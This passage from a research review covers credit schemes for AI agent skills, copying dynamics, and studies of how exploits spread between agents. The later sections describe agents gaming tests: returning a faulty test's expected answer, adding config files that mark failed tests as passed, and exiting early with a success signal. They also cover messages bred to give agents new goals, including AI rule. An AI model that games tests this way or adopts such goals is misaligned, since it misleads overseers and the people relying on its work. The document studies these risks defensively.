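EpochX is designed to record which skills an agent used and whether the requester accepted the work, so it could apply the first and third checks fairly easily. The second check requires reliable ownership records, and the fourth requires an estimate of the skill's marginal contribution.

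Wang and colleagues also leave open how α should change with repeated use. A fixed payment per use gives the creator of a popular skill a growing income, but it also lets a mutual adoption pact keep earning. Payments could instead shrink with each use. If the first use earns 10 credits and each later one earns 10% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 100 credits. That would limit the income from a pact, but a skill that helped in 10,000 tasks would earn hardly more than one that helped in 50. Its creator could also restart the payments by publishing a slightly altered copy.

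Whether a pact is profitable also depends on who pays, which the formula does not specify. The partners can profit if the platform creates new credits for every use. If the user pays the creator instead, the partners' payments cancel out and both lose whatever the bad skills cost them. But charging the user also discourages some useful adoption, because an agent might avoid a skill that would save it 1 credit of computing if using it costs 2.

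So far, the evidence for EpochX consists of three cases. In one, the worker adapted an existing skill to make two promotional videos, earned a 50-credit bounty and produced a new skill. In another, the requester rejected a research paper, then accepted it after the worker used additional skills to improve it. The third describes how people and agents could organise a house move. Wang and colleagues do not report what any skill's creator earned from reuse, including the creator of the original video skill. The cases illustrate how work could move through the marketplace, but they provide no evidence of how reuse payments affect what agents build.

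### Beach.science's plan to reward citations

Beach.science is a public forum where AI agents post hypotheses and analyses and respond to one another. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to reward useful contributions with computing power. The forum would assess each contribution's rigour, novelty and usefulness to other agents, measuring usefulness by engagement and citations.

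The plan responds to problems on Moltbook, a social network for agents where votes determined how visible posts were. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies became prominent, and about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Beach.science would make popularity only one part of the assessment. Even so, a citation may point out an error, and a bad hypothesis may attract many replies because it is wrong.

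Rewarding agents with computing power could also widen early differences between them. An agent that earns more than it uses can post more, which gives it more chances to be cited. Weidener and colleagues had not yet launched the reward system when they described it, so there are no results on whether it favours good work. At that point, the forum's 52 agents had posted 924 hypotheses.

### What counts of installations and copies leave out

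Outside these credit schemes, agents and their owners share many skills. Many use Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. In October 2026, Jones reported in *Agent Skills* that the registry skills.sh had listed a million skills in seven months, with nearly 280 million installations. Vercel's *Skills night* had earlier described two million installations as "real signal".

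An installation shows that someone was interested in a skill, but not that an agent ever used it. After installation, the agent compares the skill's description with each task to decide whether to load it. A skill with a vague description might sit unused on thousands of computers, yet its author would still earn credits for each installation if installations were what counted.

Copies are another poor measure. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Only 1,877,981 of the texts were distinct, so 50.5% of the files were exact copies of another file in the collection. The real duplication is higher, because a copy with a single changed character counts as a distinct text.

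People made many of these copies without choosing each skill individually. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the files' histories to reconstruct how skills had spread and found that people mostly copied whole collections at once. If someone copies a collection of 200 skills to get one of them, a payment per copy would also reward whoever wrote the other 199.

Deciding who should earn credits is also hard. Seddik first ranked repositories by how many others shared their skills, ignoring dates. Only 7 of the top 20 kept their places when Seddik credited repositories only for skills they had held first. The rest had picked up popular skills late.

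Even the dated records often point to the wrong source. In 1,534 cases, the software that installed a skill had also recorded where it came from. Seddik's method identified the same source only 26.7% of the time, because it usually credited a large catalogue that also held the skill. An adoption reward based on this method would pay many distributors instead of authors. Distributors do useful work by helping others find skills, but a designer should deliberately decide how much to pay them for it.

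### Are popular skills safer?

Adoption counts would be more useful if agents and their owners tended to avoid dangerous skills. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) reports that security scans had marked more than 30% of 26,502 skills collected from ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent, as suspicious or malicious. Most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads, and fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the popular skills were safer than the others.

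Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *SkillProbe*, which used AI agents to audit ClawHub's 2,500 most-downloaded skills. The audit looked for malicious code, differences between a skill's documentation and what its code did, and dangerous combinations of skills.

| Result of the audit | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Approved with no findings | 9.9% |
| Approved with minor findings | 59.8% |
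| Conditional, with possible risks | 30.4% |

Guo and colleagues write that more than 90% of these popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the 59.8% that their own system approved. The conditional group is a better measure of serious concern, although it also includes some low-risk problems and cases that a person needs to check.

They sorted the skills by number of downloads and divided them into 25 equal groups. The conditional share stayed between 20% and 35% in every group, with no clear improvement among the most popular skills. But even the least popular skills in the sample were among the most downloaded tenth of the registry, so the audit cannot show whether popular skills are safer than those that hardly anyone downloads.

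The results also depend on which model does the auditing. When eight models audited the same 20 skills, the share they marked as conditional ranged from 5% to 45%. Guo and colleagues used only one of these models for the large audit. If its judgments were partly random, that randomness could have hidden a real difference between more and less popular skills.

Seddik's data from GitHub suggest that adopters may avoid some risks. Skills that bundled programs, approved the use of tools in advance or told agents to take risky actions had reached 28.6% of repositories, against the 41.1% expected if risk had made no difference. But these features show what a skill can do, not whether it is malicious. A skill for deploying software may need to run commands, while a harmless-looking skill may give bad advice. People may also copy skills with these features less often because they are more specialised.

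A platform that awarded credits for each download could withhold them until a skill passed a separate security check. That would stop some unsafe skills from earning credits, but the platform would have to repeat the check whenever the author changed the skill. It could not rely on the author's description of an update, because Huang and colleagues found that changes intended to improve security rarely reduced the risks that scanners reported.

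## When does copying between agents spread useful methods?

An agent that copies a working method avoids the effort of finding one, so a group should do better if its members can copy one another. But copying can become so common that it no longer raises anyone's average result. Anthropologists and biologists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Their models help explain why some groups of language-model agents gain from sharing their work while others gain little.

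### Why copying may leave everyone no better off

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species in a changing environment. Some members work out for themselves how to behave, which takes effort. The others copy somebody from the previous generation, which is easier but may give them behaviour that no longer suits the environment.

Suppose a current method earns 10 points and an outdated one earns nothing. A discoverer always finds a current method but spends 4 points searching, so it nets 6. A copier spends nothing and takes its method from a random agent in the previous round. Between rounds, there is a 10% chance that all earlier methods become outdated.

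If almost everyone is a discoverer, a copier gets a current method 90% of the time and earns an average of 9 points. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and the methods they pick up get older. If p is the share of agents that copy and u is the chance of a change, the share of copied methods that are still current is

(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Agents that discover their own methods earn 6 points. When half the agents copy, 82% of copied methods are current and copiers earn 8.2 points, so agents do better by copying. When 90% copy, only 47% of copied methods are current and copiers earn 4.7 points, so agents do better by discovering. The mix settles when about 83% of agents copy. At that point, 60% of copied methods are current and copiers also earn 6 points, so everyone earns the same as if nobody could copy.

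Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. It arises because a discoverer earns 6 points no matter how many others copy, and copiers must earn the same when the mix is stable. The online tutorial *Model 18* demonstrates it with 10,000 simulated agents. Copiers grew to about 80% of the population, but the average result stayed close to what discoverers earned. Copying raised the average only when the environment never changed.

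Copying can make a population worse off. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals copied their neighbours and their offspring stayed nearby, copying sometimes spread even though it left the population worse off on average than discoverers would have been alone. Under other conditions, copying raised the average.

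### Adding a bonus for being copied

A bonus for discoverers changes the mix of discoverers and copiers. The following example is an illustration added to Rogers's model, not an experimental finding. If each discoverer receives 2 points for being copied, it earns 8 in total. The mix then settles where copiers also earn 8, which requires 80% of copied methods to be current.

| Bonus per discoverer | Agents that copy | Copied methods that are current | Each agent's earnings | Average without the bonus payments |
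|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 60% | 6 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 74% | 70% | 7 | 6.74 |
| 2 | 56% | 80% | 8 | 7.11 |
| 2.5 | 37% | 85% | 8.5 | 6.93 |

Somebody has to fund the bonus, so the last column is the better measure of what the group gains. With these numbers, a bonus of 2 points produces the highest average. A larger bonus leads too many agents to search for methods they could have copied.

The illustration relies on several assumptions:

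- Every discovery works when an agent makes it, and nobody can pass off a copy or a shortcut as a discovery.
- Copiers choose at random and cannot tell whether a method is current.
- The platform can trace each copied method back to its discoverer, and every discoverer receives the same bonus.
- The money comes from outside the group or from an equal charge on every agent.
- Agents keep switching between copying and discovering until neither earns more.

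The bonus works only if the platform traces each method to the agent that discovered it. If the platform instead pays whichever agent a copier took the method from, copiers and discoverers are equally likely to receive the bonus, so no agent has an extra reason to discover, and the share of current methods falls back to 60%. Seddik's reconstruction of how skills spread on GitHub usually credited a large catalogue instead of the recorded source, and a platform could easily make the same mistake.

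*Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar model in which agents benefit from having an audience. Informed agents make their own forecasts, which are right 52% of the time, while followers adopt the majority view among the agents they listen to. An agent's success increases with its accuracy and the number of agents listening to it, and decreases with the effort it spends gathering information.

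When the reward for having an audience was small, informed agents died out and the followers' accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. With a moderate reward, informed agents could survive, and followers became more accurate than them by combining their forecasts. A large reward also failed. Followers that sought out original opinions had few listeners themselves, so they disappeared and left the informed agents without an audience. This reason differs from the one in the table.

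The moderate reward also attracted imitators. When de Courson and colleagues let agents appear original by adopting whichever view was in the minority, followers no longer benefited. The benefit returned when informed agents were accurate enough for the imitators' mistakes to stand out. Likewise, an adoption bonus could support real discoveries only if adopters can tell them from imitations.

### Copying first, then checking

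*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007), the main later answer to Rogers, proposed that individuals copy first and search for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. This strategy needs no bonus, and it always does better than pure copying and usually does better than pure discovery. It can fail to last if copying is very inaccurate, if the environment changes very often, or if copying takes much more effort than discovering.

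In the numerical example, suppose every agent copies a method, tests it without losing points, and searches only if it fails. All the agents then finish each round with a current method, so copying works in 90% of the following rounds. An agent earns 10 points when the copy works and 6 when it has to search, for an average of 9.6. This is higher than the 7.11-point average under the best bonus, and would still be higher if each test subtracted up to about 2.5 points.

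Testing works for code that an agent can run, but not for a forecast whose outcome is still unknown. It also detects only methods that have failed. Suppose ten agents share a method worth 10 points to each, and one of them could find a method worth 12 by spending 4. Searching would reduce that agent's earnings for the round from 10 to 8, so it has no reason to look. But if the other nine then copied the new method, the group would gain 20 points for the 4 spent. A bonus of slightly more than 0.22 points per adoption would make the search worthwhile for that agent. Adoption rewards may therefore be most useful for encouraging agents to improve on methods that already work.

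### Sharing skills in Minecraft

Rogers listed four behaviours missing from the model that might explain why copying helps in practice: preferring to copy successful peers, favouring useful behaviours, improving what is copied, and considering the quality of the available information before deciding to copy. Recent systems of language-model agents add some of these by choosing methods or partners based on results. None of the four systems described below rewards contributors when others adopt their work, so they provide evidence about copying but not about adoption bonuses.

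*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) tested groups of three agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools. Each agent played in its own world and wrote skills as short programs. The system shared each program word for word, along with its author's name and its record of successes and failures. An agent saw the 20 skills with the best records and others that matched its current goal. Only a skill's author could revise or withdraw it.

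The agents also wrote notes about what they had learned. Every two game days, the system merged these notes into a shared collection, combining duplicates and resolving contradictions. Memories about an agent's own location or possessions stayed private.

The hardest goals were to obtain obsidian, a rare material, and use it to build a gateway to the Nether, a dangerous region. The table shows how many of 30 agents reached each goal within 30 game days.

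| Condition | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether | Deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 24 | 6 | 4 | 16.2 |
| No sharing between agents | 21 | 2 | 1 | 17.4 |
| Skills shared, but notes left unmerged | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 |
| No lasting memory, reflection or skills | 16 | 0 | 0 | 27.9 |
| Echo, an earlier method | 26 | 0 | 0 | 73.6 |
| Voyager, an earlier method | 1 | 0 | 0 | 228.9 |

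Sharing had little effect on survival. Agents that kept their own memories and skills but shared nothing already achieved about 90% of the reduction in deaths. The effect on exploration appears larger but is uncertain. Three times as many agents obtained obsidian with sharing as without it, yet a gap this large in favour of sharing would arise by chance about one time in eight, even if all the agents had been independent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per condition are too few to show which parts of the system mattered.

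How the agents shared their notes may also matter. When they shared notes without merging them, fewer agents made diamond tools than when they shared nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that repeated accounts of similar failures crowded out practical advice. The difference in tool-making could be due to chance too, but it is a reason not to assume that more sharing is always better.

The agents used one another's skills, whereas nearly all assets on EvoMap went unused. Between 62% and 65% of skill calls used a skill that another agent had written. On the main model, other agents had written about two-thirds of the available skills, so this is roughly the share one would expect if authorship made no difference. About 94% of these calls succeeded on that model, but success meant only that the program returned without an error, so a successful call did not necessarily help the agent.

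Yuan and colleagues also gave one group's accumulated knowledge to new agents running on a weaker model. Seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without it, and deaths fell from 25.7 to 19.7 per agent. With only three runs in each condition, this is modest evidence that agents can benefit from methods discovered by a different model.

### Keeping bad lessons out of a library

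An agent can complete a task successfully even if some of its steps didn't help. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to identify why a task succeeded before changing a shared skill library. After each task, the system divides the agent's work into smaller parts and judges whether each result came from a skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. It adds or revises a skill only if the agent discovered something that worked and that other tasks could reuse. Before the next task, a separate agent searches the library and recommends a few relevant skills.

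Liu and colleagues compared SkillsVote with two other ways of learning from past work. ReasoningBank stores general lessons, while skill-creator turns completed tasks into skills without first working out what caused the success. All three started with empty libraries. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with having no library, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (731 software repairs).

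| Model and test | SkillsVote | skill-creator | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, command line | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, command line | +1.1 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, command line | +0.9 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.2, software repair | +2.7 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, software repair | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, software repair | +1.2 | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The gains from SkillsVote are small, and any one could be due to chance, but all six results improved. The other methods made GPT-5.5, the strongest model, worse on both tests. This fits the idea that a library should be selective about what it accepts, though the methods differ in other ways.

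Choosing which skills to show also mattered. On the hardest command-line tasks, giving agents the whole library that SkillsVote had built during the test produced average gains of 3.3 points on some tasks and losses of 6.7 on others. When agents were shown recommended skills instead, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points, so the library no longer caused net harm but still brought no net benefit.

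Libraries built in advance gave more varied results. A library that SkillsVote built from earlier command-line tasks raised scores by 7.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. A library of 10,000 selected open-source skills lowered scores in three of six comparisons. Agents therefore seem to gain more from methods that have worked on similar tasks than from a large general collection.

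These comparisons do not isolate the effect of sharing between agents, because SkillsVote carries lessons from one task to another and no condition separates an agent's own discoveries from those of its peers. The study supports checking methods before reusing them, whoever wrote them.

### Learning whom to consult

Agents may miss good methods because they stop looking too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model 50 chances to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the model had to learn from experience. In 30 runs each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one.

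A little bad luck is enough to cause this mistake. After each peer has answered one question, there is a 20% chance that the worse peer was right and the better one wrong. An agent that then always chooses the peer with the better record may never consult the better peer again.

Choi and colleagues' remedy, MACE, adds an uncertainty bonus when an agent compares its peers:

score = expected benefit + α × uncertainty.

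The uncertainty is larger for peers the agent has rarely consulted in similar situations, and α sets how much it counts. After consulting a peer, the agent revises its answer, and MACE updates its estimate using the average of the new answer's quality and how much it improved. The feedback depends on the benefit to the agent asking for help, and the peer that helps receives nothing.

The researchers compared MACE with random choice, a fixed partner, and agents given the same information and told to balance trying new peers with consulting good ones. In one test, each of ten agents held a different passage, and only two of the passages helped answer the question. The useful passages moved between agents from question to question, but the instructed agents kept returning to the same peers and did worse than agents choosing at random. In a group of different models, GPT-5 consulted the much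 weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

MACE reduced regret, which here means the benefit an agent loses by not choosing the best available peer. It kept its advantage after learning stopped and did better than the other methods on a new set of questions. Agents in the random condition still consulted one another, so the comparison measures the value of choosing partners well, not how much the agents gained from consulting anyone at all.

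### When success is misleading

Copying successful peers can backfire if their methods do damage that appears later. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had language-model agents share a fishery. Catching more fish helped an agent in the short run, but overfishing by the group reduced future catches. Nobody told the agents how their actions affected later results. They could punish one another, learn from descriptions of how their peers had done, and vote on a rule for the group.

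Gupta and colleagues removed social learning, the group vote, or both. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

| What agents could do | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from peers nor vote | 16.2 rounds |
| Learn from peers only | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote only | 27.1 rounds |

Learning from peers added little on its own, while voting added about 11 rounds. The researchers explain that agents often imitated short-term winners, especially in groups that began with selfish aims. In some of those groups, voting alone worked better than voting combined with learning from peers. Learning from peers helped more in some groups that began with altruistic aims, where early success was a better sign of what would last.

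The agents that overfished eventually suffered for it, but so did everyone else, and the losses came after the large catches had made overfishing look worth copying. A coding team could face the same problem if one agent finishes quickly by skipping tests and its teammates spend the following week fixing the errors. To make copying useful, the team would need to judge the method after that week and include its effect on others.

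### Conditions for useful copying

Together, the models and experiments suggest four conditions under which copying is more likely to spread useful methods. An adoption bonus could make each condition more or less likely to hold, depending on how the platform pays it.

| Condition | What a platform could do |
|---|---|
| Agents can check whether a method works | Pay only for uses that pass a test the contributor did not write |
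| Adopters bear the results of their choices | Count only uses in tasks that affect the adopter's reward, including later losses |
| Outdated methods leave circulation | Track recent results separately and withdraw methods that stop working |
| Some agents keep exploring | Offer new methods to a random share of adopters and pay for improvements |

The checks themselves have to be sound, because agents can also copy ways of cheating a weak test.

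A bonus could also undermine rules that work without one. In OpenKAGE, an author loses nothing by withdrawing a skill that has stopped working. If the author earned a point per adoption and the skill still attracted 20 adoptions a day, the author would give up 20 points a day by withdrawing it. The platform would then need to take that decision away from the author or stop awarding points for uses that fail.

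## When does copying between agents spread errors and exploits?

Agents that copy whatever appears to work will also copy some methods that don't work. An error makes the adopter's own work worse, so an adopter that discovers it has a reason to drop it. An exploit is harder to eliminate because it raises the adopter's score through a flaw in the grading and harms whoever needed the work done. In 2026, several research teams observed exploits, biases and unwanted goals spreading between agents, although the agents that started the spread were not rewarded for being copied.

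### A test that honest code cannot pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so correct code always failed a test. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code that recognised particular test inputs. Agents that could not complete the task were supposed to stop and explain why. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer listed in the test file.

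Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise. Every correct solution was therefore labelled "rejected", while cheats that passed the tests were labelled "accepted". Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

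Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

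In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents were not randomly assigned to see one. A team with an honest record had already completed a round without cheating, perhaps because its problem made cheating less tempting.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by writing the record in advance. The table shows how many agents cheated.

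| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and two small open models, cheated more often when shown an accepted cheat, and a single example produced most of the increase. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

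### Permission or a working method?

An accepted cheat might lead other agents to cheat by showing them that nobody enforces the rule. It might also show them how to pass a test that their correct code keeps failing. Four results for GPT-5.6 Luna help separate these explanations.

| What agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The sentence about acceptance, but no cheat | 30 of 68 (44%) |
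| A teammate's cheat, with no label or sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat, its "accepted" label and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Both explanations seem right. The sentence raised cheating even though it contained no method, and the unlabelled cheat raised it even though nobody had approved the code. The rows come from three experiments, and the agents in the second row worked alone, so the difference between 44% and 64% is only a rough guide to which explanation matters more.

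Changing the label of an identical cheat also had a large effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Removing the labels but keeping the sentence reduced cheating much less, from 96% to 88% (81 to 74 of 84 agents). Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its behaviour. Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model. On a scale where 1 meant that the instructions allowed cheating, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabelled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlapped.

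In the first experiment, every agent that cheated copied the idea but wrote its own code. A platform that counted only identical copies would have missed all of these adoptions.

### Rejections and warnings

Vaid next replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code had stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

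Warnings worked better, especially before the cheat was accepted. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a chat message from an honest agent cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so after the same warning about an accepted one. In teams with one initial cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But when an honest agent put a note above its own code in the record, copying hardly changed.

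Cheating also carried over to new problems, mainly within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid tested how far a cheat could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, with or without warnings about the test.

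On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they gave warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the warnings experiment, because agents with cheating neighbours were also more likely to be in networks without warnings.

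On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though a planted agent was cheating in their network too. One visible cheat is not always enough to spread cheating, and the paper does not explain why the second problem was different.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such cheats start in ordinary use. However, Axios reported that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in began by cheating on a security test.

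### Exploits that an agent learned in training

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started with agents that had learned to cheat through training. They created these source agents in three steps:

1. They trained a model on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described, and condemned, three ways to fool a common testing program.
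2. They gave it ordinary training in following instructions, with no examples of cheating.
3. They used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, rewarding any code that passed the vulnerable tests.

Two of the resulting models became sources of cheats. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly added a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly ended the program with a success signal before the tests could fail. Models that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning spread almost no cheats.

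Hu and colleagues then gave other models access to the sources' work in four ways. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the vulnerable tests and failed a stricter check. The table shows results for the Qwen source.

| Model receiving the work | Ten code examples | Ten examples, after failing the tests | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
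| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

The columns measure different things, so values are best compared within a column. The second counts only problems on which the model's first attempt failed, and the last counts problems on which any attempt cheated. Even so, a model that resists one route may be vulnerable to another. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the cheat from code examples but often carried it out when a planning agent recommended it.

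The form of the cheat also mattered. Models copied the configuration file, which looked like a normal part of a project, much more often than the Gemma source's bare command to exit. But the exit command became more persuasive as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed it along a chain, because later agents placed it inside otherwise normal code and added comments justifying it. Qwen3-235B cheated 15.6% of the time when given ten examples from the original Gemma source, and 87.1% of the time when given ten from the sixth agent in the chain.

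Cheating also brought the source more work. Several coordinating agents, which assigned tasks partly based on past test results, picked the cheating source more often than an honest version of the same model. They could therefore reward the cheating source without copying its exploit.

### Why exploits spread on hard problems

Hu and colleagues give a formula for whether a rare exploit will spread. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs chosen at random, and a small share x of them contain the exploit. The chance of seeing one exploit is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent copies an exploit when it sees one, and u the chance that it passes the tests when it sees none. In the next round, exploits make up about kθx/u of the passing programs, so their share changes by a factor of

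R = kθ/u.

If agents see five programs and copy an exploit 10% of the time, R is 0.625 on problems where they pass 80% of the time when they don't copy it. The exploit then dies out because honest solutions crowd it out of the record. If they pass only 25% of the time without copying, R is 2, and the exploit's share doubles each round while it remains small. Vaid's task is an extreme case, in which every accepted program was a cheat because honest code never passed.

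The same effect appeared when an agent combined several candidates into a final answer. Cheats often survived if no honest candidate had passed, but almost never if one had. A separate agent that checked the final code also blocked most cheats, but most checkers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the vulnerable tests, much as an "accepted" label encouraged copying in Vaid's teams.

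### Two rankings of models

The two studies' results seem to conflict on which models are most at risk. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied readily, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Hu and colleagues' code-example test, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most often, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

Part of the answer may be that the studies tested different model versions. Claude Opus 5 copied far less often than Claude Opus 4.7 in the same test, so a company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will behave.

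The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to report a problem, both of which the models in the other study lacked. Claude Opus 5.5 may follow such a rule closely, so its behavior under the rule would not show how it behaves without one.

Vaid's agents could also run the tests and see their correct code fail. GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1% of cases when it had one attempt and no feedback, but in 15% to 25% of cases when it had failed and received the test results, which is closer to the situation in Vaid's experiments. Hu and colleagues add that a model may rarely copy a trick because it is unable to use it, though this seems unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

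### Messages selected for spreading

The nearest thing to an adoption reward in this research is the selection process in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to write and revise messages meant to give agents a new goal and make them pass it on. After each round, they kept the versions that spread best. No agent was rewarded for spreading a message, but the messages were selected in much the same way as work that a platform promotes because others adopt it.

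In one setup, a planted agent promoted a new goal in messages to five others working on a coding project. An agent counted as infected if its final notes clearly argued for that goal. Messages promoting whale welfare spread to several models, and so did some promoting AI rule over humans, though harmful goals generally spread less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the message about AI rule.

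In another setup, agents met in pairs and lost their memory between meetings, so a message survived only if its recipient saved it in a file. Some messages kept spreading through ten meetings, so their adoption counts would have stayed high, even though their original meaning faded. One began as a call for AI rights and ended as a tradition of agents acknowledging each other.

To preserve the messages' meaning, Papadopoulos and colleagues had to select them for content as well as spread. Many of the successful messages then included instructions to copy the text word for word. An adoption bonus could favour contributions with similar instructions, such as a skill that includes a request for its user to recommend it to others.

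The spread also depended on where agents saved the message. Agents that stored it in a file loaded at every start infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that stored it elsewhere. The message spread less when agents had a task to do, mostly because the task diverted infected agents from passing it on.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's permanent instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even when messages were bred to overcome the warning. Breeding also failed to produce messages that spread well on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such messages on Moltbook, a real social network, but no evidence that any were very successful.

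Some influences may be harder to warn against because they contain no visible argument. In *Thought Virus*, researchers gave one agent a bias using words unrelated to that bias. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not disappear.

### Noticing a bad teammate is not enough

A team might still limit the damage if its members could identify the source and work around it. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using 720 episodes of a cooking game for four GPT-5.4 mini agents. In most episodes, one player had hidden instructions to promise one thing and do another, take over teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places. Nobody copied the bad player, so the study is about whether teams can correct for bad behavior, not how it spreads.

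Teams directed a correction at the right player in at least 88% of episodes for every type of misbehaviour, but they often did not say what had gone wrong. A single message both named the player and described the problem in 61% of episodes with broken promises, but in only 31% of those with misplaced ingredients. Performance clearly recovered after detection only in the episodes with broken promises. Heo and colleagues conclude that blame helps when the same message includes a diagnosis. But they did not assign teams to send particular messages, and misplaced ingredients may be harder to work around.

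They also told some teams to identify whoever was causing a problem and correct them directly. The table shows the average number of soups served.

| Hidden misbehaviour | Ordinary monitoring | Stronger monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Broken promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Taking over jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

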